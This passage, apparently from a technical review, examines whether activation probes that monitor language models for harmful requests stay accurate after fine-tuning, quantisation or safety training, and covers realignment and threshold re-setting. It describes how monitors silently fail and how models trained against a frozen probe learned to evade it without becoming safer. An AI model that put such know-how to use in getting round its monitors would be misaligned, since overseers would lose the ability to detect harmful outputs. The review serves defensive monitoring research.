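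They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and projected the accumulated weight change onto both directions at every step. The projection onto the danger direction rose from 0 to 6.0 while a safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1.0. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout.

This is one of the few results in which an internal measurement changed well before most of the damage appeared. The projection also takes little compute once someone has trained the harmful copy. However, the danger direction and the Dolly update both came from training on supplied answers, while the safety direction came from preference training, so some of the movement along the danger direction may only reflect learning to imitate answers. Projecting the update onto a direction from a different harmless data set would show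 how much.

Springer and colleagues instead blame curvature, which bends the path of training towards safety-critical weights. Their t⁴ law, described in the first section, also depends on two other quantities. If λ is the sharpness of the safety-critical directions and γ is the strength of the bending, the early damage is at least proportional to

λγ²t⁴

where t is training time. Their experiments confirm that a few directions matter much more for safety than the rest, but they did not measure γ because the calculation is too expensive for models of this size. Whether curvature really steers training into these directions is therefore untested.

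The formula helps explain how a model that safety training had made 100 times flatter could still collapse within 25 updates. If γ is unchanged, dividing λ by 100 delays a given amount of early damage by a factor of only 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. That would be modest protection, and the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples did end up with a lower attack success rate than the released model, 59.6% against 75.4%.

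Both theories describe how the weights change, and either could be true whether or not the model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing whether they do requires measuring the activations on both kinds of prompt.

### Does the model still recognise harm?

The most direct test comes from Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat models add a few formatting tokens after the instruction.

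The researchers then looked at harmful requests that the model had mistakenly accepted. At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of these requests were closer to those of harmful requests it had refused, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those of harmless requests it had accepted. The first position thus mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse it. In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

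The harmfulness signal also survived when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, but Alpaca could have a different effect because it contains no harmful requests. A model learning to answer harmful requests in detail still needs to represent what they ask for, and training on Alpaca doesn't exercise that ability.

*DataShield* comes closer to the case of harmless data by studying benign fine-tuning of Llama3-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning, activations on harmful requests had moved far along a compliance direction but only slightly along a harmfulness direction, towards its harmless side. A large enough movement that way would lower a frozen probe's detection rate. The paper's evidence that the harmful and harmless classes stayed separate is a two-dimensional plot, and it reports no AUC or error rate.

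Lee and colleagues report the missing numbers, though again for harmful training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, their frozen probes had AUCs between 0.892 and 0.997, even in models that had almost stopped refusing. Probes on base models that had never had safety training separated the same prompts nearly as well, with AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions.

That supports the idea that the representation of harm comes mostly from pretraining, as Guo and colleagues assume. It also means that a high AUC is not evidence that a model's safety training is intact, because a model that never had any would score almost as high.

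### Where a monitor should read

A probe for harmful requests can therefore stay accurate while the model answers those requests, provided it reads at the right position. A probe at the end of the instruction mainly detects harmfulness and should keep working after the model stops refusing. A probe at the end of the prompt mainly detects the coming refusal, so it could start to miss harmful requests once the model answers them. *HARC* extends both directions to the tokens of the answer, on the hypothesis that a model may still represent harmfulness while answering a request it should have refused.

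The accuracy of such a monitor is less certain. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which classifies requests by their position relative to the harmful and harmless clusters. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the separate guard model Llama Guard 3 8B. A later audit, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), found a pooled AUC of only 0.65 for Latent Guard. Reading a single layer raised it to 0.741, and learning the direction instead of subtracting averages raised it to 0.806.

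The audit's main conclusion, stated in its title, holds at a matched false alarm rate. If a model's own refusals detect harm as well as a probe does, the probe adds little while those refusals work. It would be useful mainly after an update has disabled them. But a fixed threshold may also fail then, as it often did in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, even when the AUC stayed high.

A different kind of monitor detects whether the model is complying. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested one that needs only ten pairs of examples to refit. After the model was fine-tuned on medical, coding, financial or general data, the refitted detector's AUC stayed within 0.006 of its value on the original model. However, someone has to refit the detector after each update.

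An operator who already runs a harmfulness probe can also track how often the model refuses the requests it flags. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful and that the model refuses all of those and nothing else. Out of a million requests, the probe flags 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so the model refuses 8.7% of flagged requests. If an update raises attack success to 85.7% and leaves the probe unaffected, that share falls to 1.2%, while the overall flag rate stays the same. Tracking this share requires no labels, and checking each answer's opening words would identify most refusals.

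## Frozen activation monitors tested on twelve kinds of update

Most operators would prefer to fit a probe once and keep using it after the model is updated. In June 2026, Evan Duan published a benchmark of how often these frozen probes keep working. Quantisation hardly affected them. Fine-tuning lowered the AUC of nearly half of them by at least 0.05, but the models still separated the classes. A correction that needs no new labels repaired every failed probe Duan tried it on. A later study with differently built probes found almost no failures of this kind, so failure rates may depend on how the probe was fitted as well as on the update.

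### Four probes, two models, 2,520 cells

Duan trained probes for four properties on two open chat models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The privacy probe, trained on pairs of texts that otherwise match, detects whether a text contains actual personal data. The second probe detects harmfulness, and the third, trained on synthetic examples, detects high-stakes situations. Duan calls the fourth "refusal-compliance", but it distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe prompts that resemble them and does not detect whether the model refuses.

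Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation. The other seven were fine-tuning runs that used LoRA, merged LoRA (which adds the trained matrices to the original weights) or QLoRA (which trains a LoRA addition on top of a model stored in 4 bits). Duan read each property at six layers with five random seeds. A full grid would have 2,880 cells, but three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen2.5-7B, which leaves 2,520.

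Shire and Kim (2026) restate Duan's criteria in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. A cell is eligible if the probe's AUC was at least 0.75 before the update. It has a big drop if the AUC falls by 0.05 or more, and it fails operationally if the AUC ends below 0.70. An eligible cell with either problem is stale.

| Update | Big drop | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
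| Quantisation | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate or merged | about 43% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 13.75% |

Duan's explanation for the gap is that quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, aims to keep the model's outputs the same, and apparently keeps most of the geometry too.

The differences between probes were just as large. The privacy probe had a big drop in 57% of its cells, the harmfulness probe in 36%, the high-stakes probe in 21% and the refusal-compliance probe in 8%. These rates average about 30%, well below the rate for any kind of fine-tuning, so they must include the quantised models, which make up a third of the cells. Among fine-tuned models alone, the rate must be roughly four fifths for the privacy probe and about half for the harmfulness probe.

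Duan suggests that privacy is a narrow property stored in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces, and two of the seven fine-tuning runs trained the models directly on personal data. The privacy probe was also weaker before the update. In the cells Duan later used to test repairs, its AUC started at 0.855, compared with 0.951 for the harmfulness probe. A fall of 0.16 would make the privacy probe unusable by Duan's definition, while the harmfulness probe would have to fall by more than 0.25.

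Duan concludes from the fourth probe's stability that retraining a behaviour need not make its monitor stale. But this probe distinguishes two kinds of prompt; it doesn't monitor the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses and leave its representation of harmful prompts almost intact, so a probe of this kind might well survive. A probe that predicts whether the model will refuse could do much worse. In a small check on 12 cells, Duan found that a monitor applied to the model's responses lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for one applied to prompts.

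### Refitting the failed probes

A fall in AUC could mean that the classes have moved together or that the probe is looking in the wrong direction. To find out which, Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations in 42 cells and computed how much of the loss they recovered:

recovery = (AUC_refitted − AUC_frozen) / (AUC_before − AUC_frozen)

The median was 0.981. A frozen probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 would, at that rate, return to 0.898.

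This rules out a loss of separation as the usual cause, at least in those cells. An offset alone can't explain the failures either, because it doesn't change the AUC, though offsets may also have occurred. The best separating direction must have changed, either through a rotation or because the clouds stretched along the direction the old probe measures.

### Realignment without labels

Refitting needs labelled examples. Duan's alternative is to keep the old probe and translate the new activations into the old model's coordinates. An operator first runs a set of unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model. For each prompt i this gives an old activation xᵢ and a new one x′ᵢ. The next step is to find a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible, for example by minimising

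Σᵢ ‖A x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The frozen probe then reads the translated activation:

score = w · (A x′) + b

Each combination of model, update and layer has one matrix, A, which all the probes at that layer share. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, suppose an update rotates the whole plane by 60 degrees around the harmless centre. The matrix A would rotate it back, returning the harmful centre from (2, 3.46) to (4, 0), and the old probe would work as before.

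The method can't restore a distinction that the model has lost. Since w · (A x′) equals (Aᵀw) · x′, the repaired probe is a linear probe on the new activations with coefficients Aᵀw, so it can't outperform the best linear probe fitted with labels. Successful realignment is therefore further evidence that the classes remained separable after the update. Dingeto's remapping of small models, which also needed no labels, supports the same conclusion.

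Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from three updates, fitting the matrix on one set of prompts and testing it on another. Of these, 111 were stale: 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high-stakes and 9 for refusal-compliance. Realignment repaired all 111 by Duan's criterion. Random rotations and matrices fitted to randomly mismatched pairs of old and new activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on the correct pairing.

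The success rate is perfect, but the criterion is lenient. A repair counts as successful if it recovers at least half of the lost AUC or restores the AUC to above 0.70. Under a literal reading, a harmfulness probe whose AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would meet the second condition without any repair. The repaired AUCs are more convincing. With the best label-free map, the privacy probe reached 0.853 to 0.861 (0.855 before the update) and the harmfulness probe 0.954 to 0.958 (0.951 before).

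Duan also reports that no cell needed its scores recalibrated, but the only test was AUC, which cannot show whether recalibration is needed. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and recalibration rescales them without changing that order.

Shire and Kim point out that Duan gives the formula for the map but no method of fitting it. They tried ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in A, and the orthogonal Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections. Neither method made any probe stale, but their frozen probes had not been stale before, so there was no large loss of AUC to repair. The false positive rate at the old threshold often remained far from its target.

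They also describe a concurrent study that followed probes through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the loss in probe performance occurred in the supervised stage. Label-free alignment recovered much of this loss, but in some cases it levelled off below a refitted probe or did worse than the frozen one. Realignment takes little effort, so it is worth trying first, but an operator should still score some labelled prompts afterwards.

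### Predicting which probes will fail

Re-testing every probe after every update takes time, so Duan tried to predict the failures. The predictors, such as random forests, used only facts available before anyone tests the updated model, including the kind of update, the property, the layer, the probe's original AUC and the distance between the class centres. Duan compared the predictors with lookup tables that give the average change for similar cells.

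Duan tested whether the predictions generalise by leaving out part of the data during training and predicting the changes in that part. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
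| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Duan had set an improvement of 0.05 as the bar for success, and the predictor met it in three of the four tests. It missed in the test on a new model, where it had only one other model to learn from. When an operator can re-test only 30% of the cells, following the predictor's ranking finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler methods.

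The predictions are too coarse to replace testing the probes directly. Their average error was 0.024, about half the fall that defines a big drop. Most of their accuracy came from basic facts about the cell, since leaving out all measurements of the probe and its activations raised the error only to 0.026. Checking a probe takes one forward pass per labelled prompt, so someone who runs only a few probes may as well check them all.

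### Why another study found almost no stale probes

Shire and Kim applied Duan's AUC criteria to 18 comparisons based on 16 public model updates. Several of the updates turned a base model into a chat model, which is a much larger change than a short LoRA run. No probe was stale, and the largest change in AUC was 0.0058. Shire and Kim also did nine LoRA runs of their own and found no stale probes when they averaged over five seeds.

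Part of the difference comes from the choice of layer. Shire and Kim's main results use the layer where the probe worked best before the update, while Duan's rates cover six layers per model. But layer choice can't explain all of it, because Shire and Kim also tested every second layer in their first set of updates, and only 2 of 156 cells had a big drop or ended below 0.70.

The way they fitted the probes may matter more. They trained each probe on 3,200 prompts with a penalty on large coefficients, and chose the penalty's strength by testing on held-out prompts. When they used their software's default penalty, which is much weaker, the largest fall in AUC at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. A weakly penalised probe can rely on small details of the activations that happen to separate its training prompts, and an update may easily disturb those details. The two studies also differ in their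 models, data and updates, so this explanation remains a guess until someone fits both kinds of probe to the same fine-tuned models.

If Duan's failure rates are typical, every fine-tuning run puts an operator's probes at risk. But if the rates mainly reflect fragile probes, operators could prevent many of the failures by fitting the probes better before any update.

### Probes that measure distances to fixed examples

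An operator can also change what the probe reads. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. The angle between an activation u and an anchor's activation v is

s(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles, and an ordinary linear probe is trained on these lists. The local version uses the activations at one layer, while the global version joins the activations from several layers into one vector before computing the angles.

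Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's setup with XSTest prompts on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They froze the probes, then quantised the models or trained them on 256 or 512 refusal examples. The table gives the range of average changes in AUC. For standard and local probes, these are averages over six layers, and the global probe combines the same six layers.

| Model | Probe | After quantisation | After refusal training |
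|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | −0.036 to −0.023 | −0.098 to −0.080 |
| | Local anchors | −0.026 to −0.023 | −0.074 to −0.040 |
| | Global anchors | −0.003 | −0.042 to −0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | −0.003 to −0.002 | −0.081 to −0.048 |
| | Local anchors | −0.004 to −0.002 | −0.130 to −0.065 |
| | Global anchors | −0.001 to +0.001 | −0.012 to −0.001 |

The standard probes' performance fell more than Duan's results would suggest. They perform the same task as Duan's refusal-compliance probe, whose median changes in the repair test were only −0.001 to −0.010. Some of the gap may arise because one badly affected layer can pull down an average but not a median. QLoRA also did not do consistently more damage than LoRA in this experiment, so Duan's higher rate for QLoRA may not generalize.

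The global probes clearly held up better, but probably not because they cancel rotations. The method seems designed to do so, since rotating all activations together leaves the angles between them unchanged. That works only if the operator also runs the anchors through the updated model. For the results in the table, Bakker and Louizos kept the old model's anchor activations, so a shared rotation would change the angles. When they recomputed the anchors with the updated model, the global probes did about as well in some settings and worse in others.

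The benefit more likely comes from combining layers than from the anchors, because the local probes also use anchors and lost more than the standard probes on the 7B model. Testing a standard probe that reads all six layers at once would show whether the anchors add any stability.

Anchors have a clearer advantage when the operator replaces the model with an unrelated one. A standard probe moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance on unsafe answers, even though the two models' activations have the same length. Bakker and Louizos transferred anchored probes between six models, using the other models to choose which probe to transfer. On average, the probes kept 85% of their above-chance AUC on two safety data sets. The results were much worse for some newer models. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC was 0.575 on one data set and 0.669 on the other, though the first figure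 is very uncertain because few of the model's answers on that data set were unsafe.

### Simulated noise that was too large

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues reported a more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026). They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from the activations of two Qwen models. When they added noise to the activations, rather than updating the models, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. They describe the noise as equivalent to a turn of about 1 degree and conclude that each model update could silently disable a classifier.

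The figure of 1 degree is wrong for the random noise in their main experiment. They scaled every activation to length 1 and then added an independent random number with standard deviation σ = 0.02 to each of its d coordinates, where d was 896 or 1,024. The total length of the noise was therefore about σ√d, which is 0.60 for d = 896. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the activation, so it turned the activation by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. A turn of 1 degree would require noise with a total length of 0.02.

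| σ | Length of the noise, 896 coordinates | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 17° |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 31° |
| 0.028 | 0.84 | 40° |
| 0.15 | 4.49 | 77° |

A real update can turn an activation by 31 degrees or more, and Hossain and colleagues' WildGuard moved much further. But a real update applies the same changed weights to every prompt, so much of the movement is shared, and a single matrix can often reverse it. Independent noise moves each prompt's activation in a different direction, which no realignment could undo. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

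Even noise of this size does not explain the sudden collapse they report. They found that the AUC fell by less than 5% for σ below 0.01 but was close to chance for σ above 0.02. For bell-shaped clouds, random noise should lower the AUC gradually. If σ = 0.01 reduced it from 0.85 to 0.80, the formula from the first section predicts about 0.72 at σ = 0.02.

Their result for a constant offset is even harder to explain. They added the same vector of length σ to every activation, which should leave the AUC unchanged apart from a tiny effect when they rescaled the activations to length 1. Yet they report that the AUC again fell to around 0.50. That suggests a fault in the evaluation, so their numbers are weak evidence about real monitors.

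Their comparison of base and chat models can't separate the effect of alignment training from the effect of model size. The classes were about 20% less separable in the chat model, which they attribute to alignment training, but the chat model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion.

Their warning about confidence does not depend on these numbers. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while its accuracy fell to about 52%. A logistic classifier's confidence is high whenever a score is far from the boundary, on either side. An update can push scores far onto the wrong side, so average confidence is a poor check on a frozen probe.

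### Training a model against its monitor

Ordinary fine-tuning moves activations without using the probe, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) trained models on the probe's scores. The study started with two models that complied with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal behavior the researchers had removed. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored every token for harmfulness, and training lowered those scores. A further penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

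Models trained with a frozen probe learned to avoid its penalty without becoming safe. The penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness of their answers stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell much further when the researchers refitted the probe after every step, though the models still almost never refused outright. Instead, they reinterpreted the request, gave empty answers or produced garbled text.

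The refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees, which may exaggerate how much the representation changed. Many coordinates carry overlapping information, so two probes can weight them very differently yet give similar scores. The angle between two probes fitted to different samples from the unchanged model would be a useful baseline.

Linear probes fitted from scratch could still detect harm in all the trained models, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two originals. Probes for dishonesty in Qwen3-14B scored 0.98 to 0.99 after similar training, compared with 0.99 before. These tests used labelled answers from existing data sets, so they show that the trained models still distinguish harmful text given as input. They are weaker evidence of whether a probe would catch harmful answers that the models generate.

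In one example, Llama answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish". A newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although the answer was harmless. Some of the signal that probes can still read may therefore reflect a text's topic rather than the harm it could do.

The frozen probe failed because its scores shifted by an offset, which does not change the AUC. Duan's criteria use only the AUC, so they could pass a monitor that has stopped flagging most harmful answers.

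## Alarm thresholds that fail while the ranking holds

Shire and Kim measured how often real updates make a frozen threshold fail while the AUC holds. For each of 16 public updates, they trained a linear probe for harmful prompts on the old model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same probe and threshold on the new model. They also tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 test cells.

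No probe became stale by Duan's criteria, yet the false positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of the 18 cells. The worst case was the update from the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version, where the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUC fell by 0.0058, the largest AUC change in any cell.

### Failing closed and failing open

Shire and Kim say that a threshold fails closed if the false positive rate at least doubles, because the monitor then blocks harmless requests that it used to allow. It fails open if the rate falls to half or less, because the monitor has become more permissive than its operator intended. The table shows seven of the 18 cells. Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are collections of prompts labelled safe or harmful.

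| Update | Prompts | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Detection | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
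| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised tuning | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | WildGuardMix | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.

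Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, so the probes could still find harmful prompts, and operators would have noticed the many false alarms. The Mistral chat update from v0.1 to v0.2 is more worrying because it halved detection, and the only sign in everyday operation would have been fewer alarms, which an operator could easily welcome. This was the only cell that failed open, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

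The exact counts depend on the cut-offs, which Shire and Kim chose after seeing the first scores. In four of the ten cells that failed closed, the range across the random splits includes the cut-off of 2, so a different sample of harmless prompts could have changed how those cells were classified.

### Why the two phases are not comparable

The threshold failed in 8 of 9 cells in the first phase of the study, which mostly covers the step from a base model to a chat model. It failed in only 3 of 9 in the second phase, which mostly covers updates to existing chat models. This could suggest that the first kind of update is more dangerous for a monitor.

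The design can't support that conclusion, because the two phases differed in more than the kind of update. In the first phase, both models received the bare text of each prompt. In the second, the chat models received each prompt inside their chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, and the probe averaged only over the user's words. In three of the nine second-phase updates, the template or its default instructions also changed, and two of those three failed closed. The updates were selected by a written rule in the second phase but not in the first.

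The results depend on how the probe reads the prompt. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with activations from the last position in the template, no cell failed closed and two more failed open. They also chose the probes' layers afresh for that test, so the change in position may not explain the whole difference.

Some outside evidence supports the natural conclusion. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B in which updating an already tuned model moved a 5% threshold less than updating the base model did.

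### The two-moment model

A false positive rate can change this much because it depends only on the upper tail of the harmless scores. Shire and Kim's two-moment model describes those scores by their mean and standard deviation. It takes every old score, shifts and stretches the whole set to the new mean and standard deviation, and counts how many now reach the threshold T. If the scores are roughly normal, the new false positive rate is

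1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation after the update.

Suppose the harmless scores start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is then 2.33. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false positive rate rises to 1 − Φ(1.03), or about 15%. So an offset of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to produce the worst result in the study. If the harmful scores move up by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change. A wider spread also raises the false positive rate, from 1% to 6% if the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5 with no offset.

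The detection rates are consistent with this explanation. If harmful scores are also roughly normal, the worst-case rise from 39.6% to 79.1% means they shifted up by about 1.1 of their standard deviations. In the cell that failed open, both rates fell by amounts that correspond to a downward shift of slightly less than one standard deviation in each class.

The model also explains why a looser threshold fails less often by this measure. An offset of 0.35 standard deviations raises a 1% false-alarm rate to 2.4%, which counts as a failure, but raises a 5% rate to 9.8%, which is just short of double. With a 5% target, Shire and Kim counted six failures instead of 11. The looser threshold isn't safer, though, because the same offset adds more false alarms in absolute terms.

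Before they had any scores from the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded their prediction that the model would fit. They then tested it on 63 cells, this time using several layers per update. Its estimate of the change in the rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of cells. A prediction of no change would have scored 65%, because the rate changed by less than that factor in 41 of the 63. The other 22 cells are a better test. The model was close in 17 of them, while a version that allowed only an offset was close in nine. Changes in spread therefore matter too, and an operator who corrects only for the shift in the mean will often get the threshold wrong.

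### Safety training moves harmless prompts

An update can raise the scores of harmless prompts by shifting their activations slightly along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA on different data sets and compared how the average harmless activation moved. After 25 steps on Alpaca, it had moved a distance of 29, measured in standard deviations of the individual coordinates, but almost exactly at right angles to the probe's direction. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, it had moved 51, with a component of about 2 along the probe's direction, towards the harmful side. In both cases most of the movement was irrelevant to the probe, and whether the threshold held depended on the small component along its direction.

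Averaged across layers, the false positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 after training on Alpaca and about 10 after training on PKU-SafeRLHF. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes harmless prompts towards the region the probe classifies as harmful, which would help explain why so many steps from base to chat model failed closed. They present this as an interpretation, and they trained only one model on each data set. If they are right, many false alarms may follow an update that made the model more cautious. Training on Alpaca, which weakened refusals in several of the experiments described earlier, had much less effect on the false positive rate.

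### A check that needs no new labels

After an update, an operator still has the harmless prompts that set the original threshold. Running them through the new model gives a new mean and standard deviation, and the two-moment model turns these into an estimate of how much the false positive rate has changed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the values before the update. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim compared the check with three alternatives on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. They used different prompts for the check and for measuring the true change.

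| Check | Failed thresholds flagged | Sound thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUC rule raised only two alarms in the whole set, although about 103 of the 156 thresholds had failed. The rule is a sound test of ranking, but the ranking rarely failed.

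The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. It compares the shares of old and new scores that fall below each value, and raises an alarm if the largest difference is too big to be chance. This makes it sensitive to changes that do little harm. An offset of 0.2 standard deviations raises the false positive rate only from 1% to 1.7%, but with 1,000 prompts the test would normally detect it at the usual 5% significance level. The test raised false alarms for nearly half of the thresholds that were still sound, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it.

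Simple counting did about as well as the estimate. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, which is an advantage because the upper tail was heavier than a normal curve's in eight of the nine main cells. The estimate could be more useful at stricter thresholds. With a target of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless prompts should produce only one false positive, so a count provides very little information, while the mean and standard deviation are still calculated from every prompt.

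The estimate did worse on some updates than the pooled figures suggest. For the Qwen2.5 update, it caught only about one failed layer in three. For the step from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, it raised a false alarm at about two of the three layers where the threshold was still sound. The 156 results come from only seven updates, so performance on an eighth could differ.

Measures of how far the model's representation has moved are a poor guide to false positives. Between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, CKA never fell below 0.993 at any layer, yet false positives more than tripled. The angle between the old and new directions is no better a guide, even to the AUC. The largest AUC change Tsatsos found came with one of the two smallest rotations. Shire and Kim add that on the models trained on another model's reasoning, Tsatsos's probes also flagged more of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, even though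 the probes' AUC held up.

### Re-setting the threshold

To repair the alarm, the operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold to the score that the top 1% of them reach. The probe stays the same. In the nine cells of the first phase, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Those averages cover many random splits, but an operator re-sets the threshold once, on one set of prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless examples this takes. To measure a false positive rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence, one needs roughly

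n = 4 / (r²p)

A 1% target therefore requires 6,400 prompts for an error of 25% and 40,000 for an error of 10%. The 1,000 prompts that Shire and Kim used give an error of about 63%, so a single re-set could leave the true rate between about 0.4% and 1.6%, which is still far better than 15%.

Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, goes further and refits the whole relation between score and false positive rate at every release. A calibrated score of 0.3 then always means that 1% of harmless inputs score at least that high, regardless of the new model's raw scores. Berlin tested the method on one credit-card fraud detector and not across an actual model update, so its value for language-model probes is untested.

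Neither method guarantees detection, because harmless prompts contain no information about how the harmful ones have shifted. Before the worst Mistral update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. After the update, the frozen threshold caught 79.1%, but only by flagging 15% of harmless ones, and the re-set threshold caught 35.1%. On WildGuardMix, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6% after the same update and re-setting. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

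The failure is worse when only the harmful cloud moves, as it does in the two-dimensional example from the first section when it rotates by 60 degrees or drifts inwards. The estimated-rate check would show no problem, and a re-set would leave the threshold where it was. False positives would remain at exactly 1% while detection fell to 37% or 9%. To notice this, an operator must also run stored harmful prompts through the new model, which requires no new labels either if the old ones were kept.

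The harmless prompts must also resemble the traffic on which the operator wants a 1% false-alarm rate. Live traffic is a poor source because it contains an unknown share of harmful requests. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the flagged share of unlabelled traffic constant across an update. It worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the method raised the threshold to keep the flagged share constant, and detection on Aegis 2.0 fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%. A stored set of harmless prompts avoids this problem, but operators must protect it from tampering because the new threshold depends entirely on its contents.

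### Why realignment can leave the threshold wrong

Realignment, which translates new activations into the old model's coordinates, repaired all of Duan's stale probes but did not reliably restore the old threshold. Shire and Kim tried it on the 18 test cells and nine LoRA runs of their own. The false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression, and in 13 with the map restricted to rotations and reflections.

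The method minimises the average error over all prompts and coordinates, but the false positive rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. A map can be accurate on average and still misplace those few prompts. Ridge regression's predictions also usually vary less than the values they predict. If the translated scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, the share above a threshold of 2.33 falls from 1% to 0.5%. The ranking of the scores can stay the same, which leaves the AUC unchanged.

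Shrinkage of this kind is probably not the whole explanation. In a separate comparison, the rotation-only map gave better false positive rates than the regression map for six of seven updates when the probes used the software's default penalty, but for only two when Shire and Kim tuned the penalty. The threshold needs checking afterwards whichever map an operator chooses.

### When during training the threshold moves

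In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tracked a threshold during training, not just at the start and end. Their method adds a gate after a model's last layer, meant to stop harmful training examples from changing the layers before it. The gate computes a score from each example's activations and blocks the example if the score is at or below a threshold. Training changes the activations the gate reads, which is also a problem for monitors that screen users' requests.

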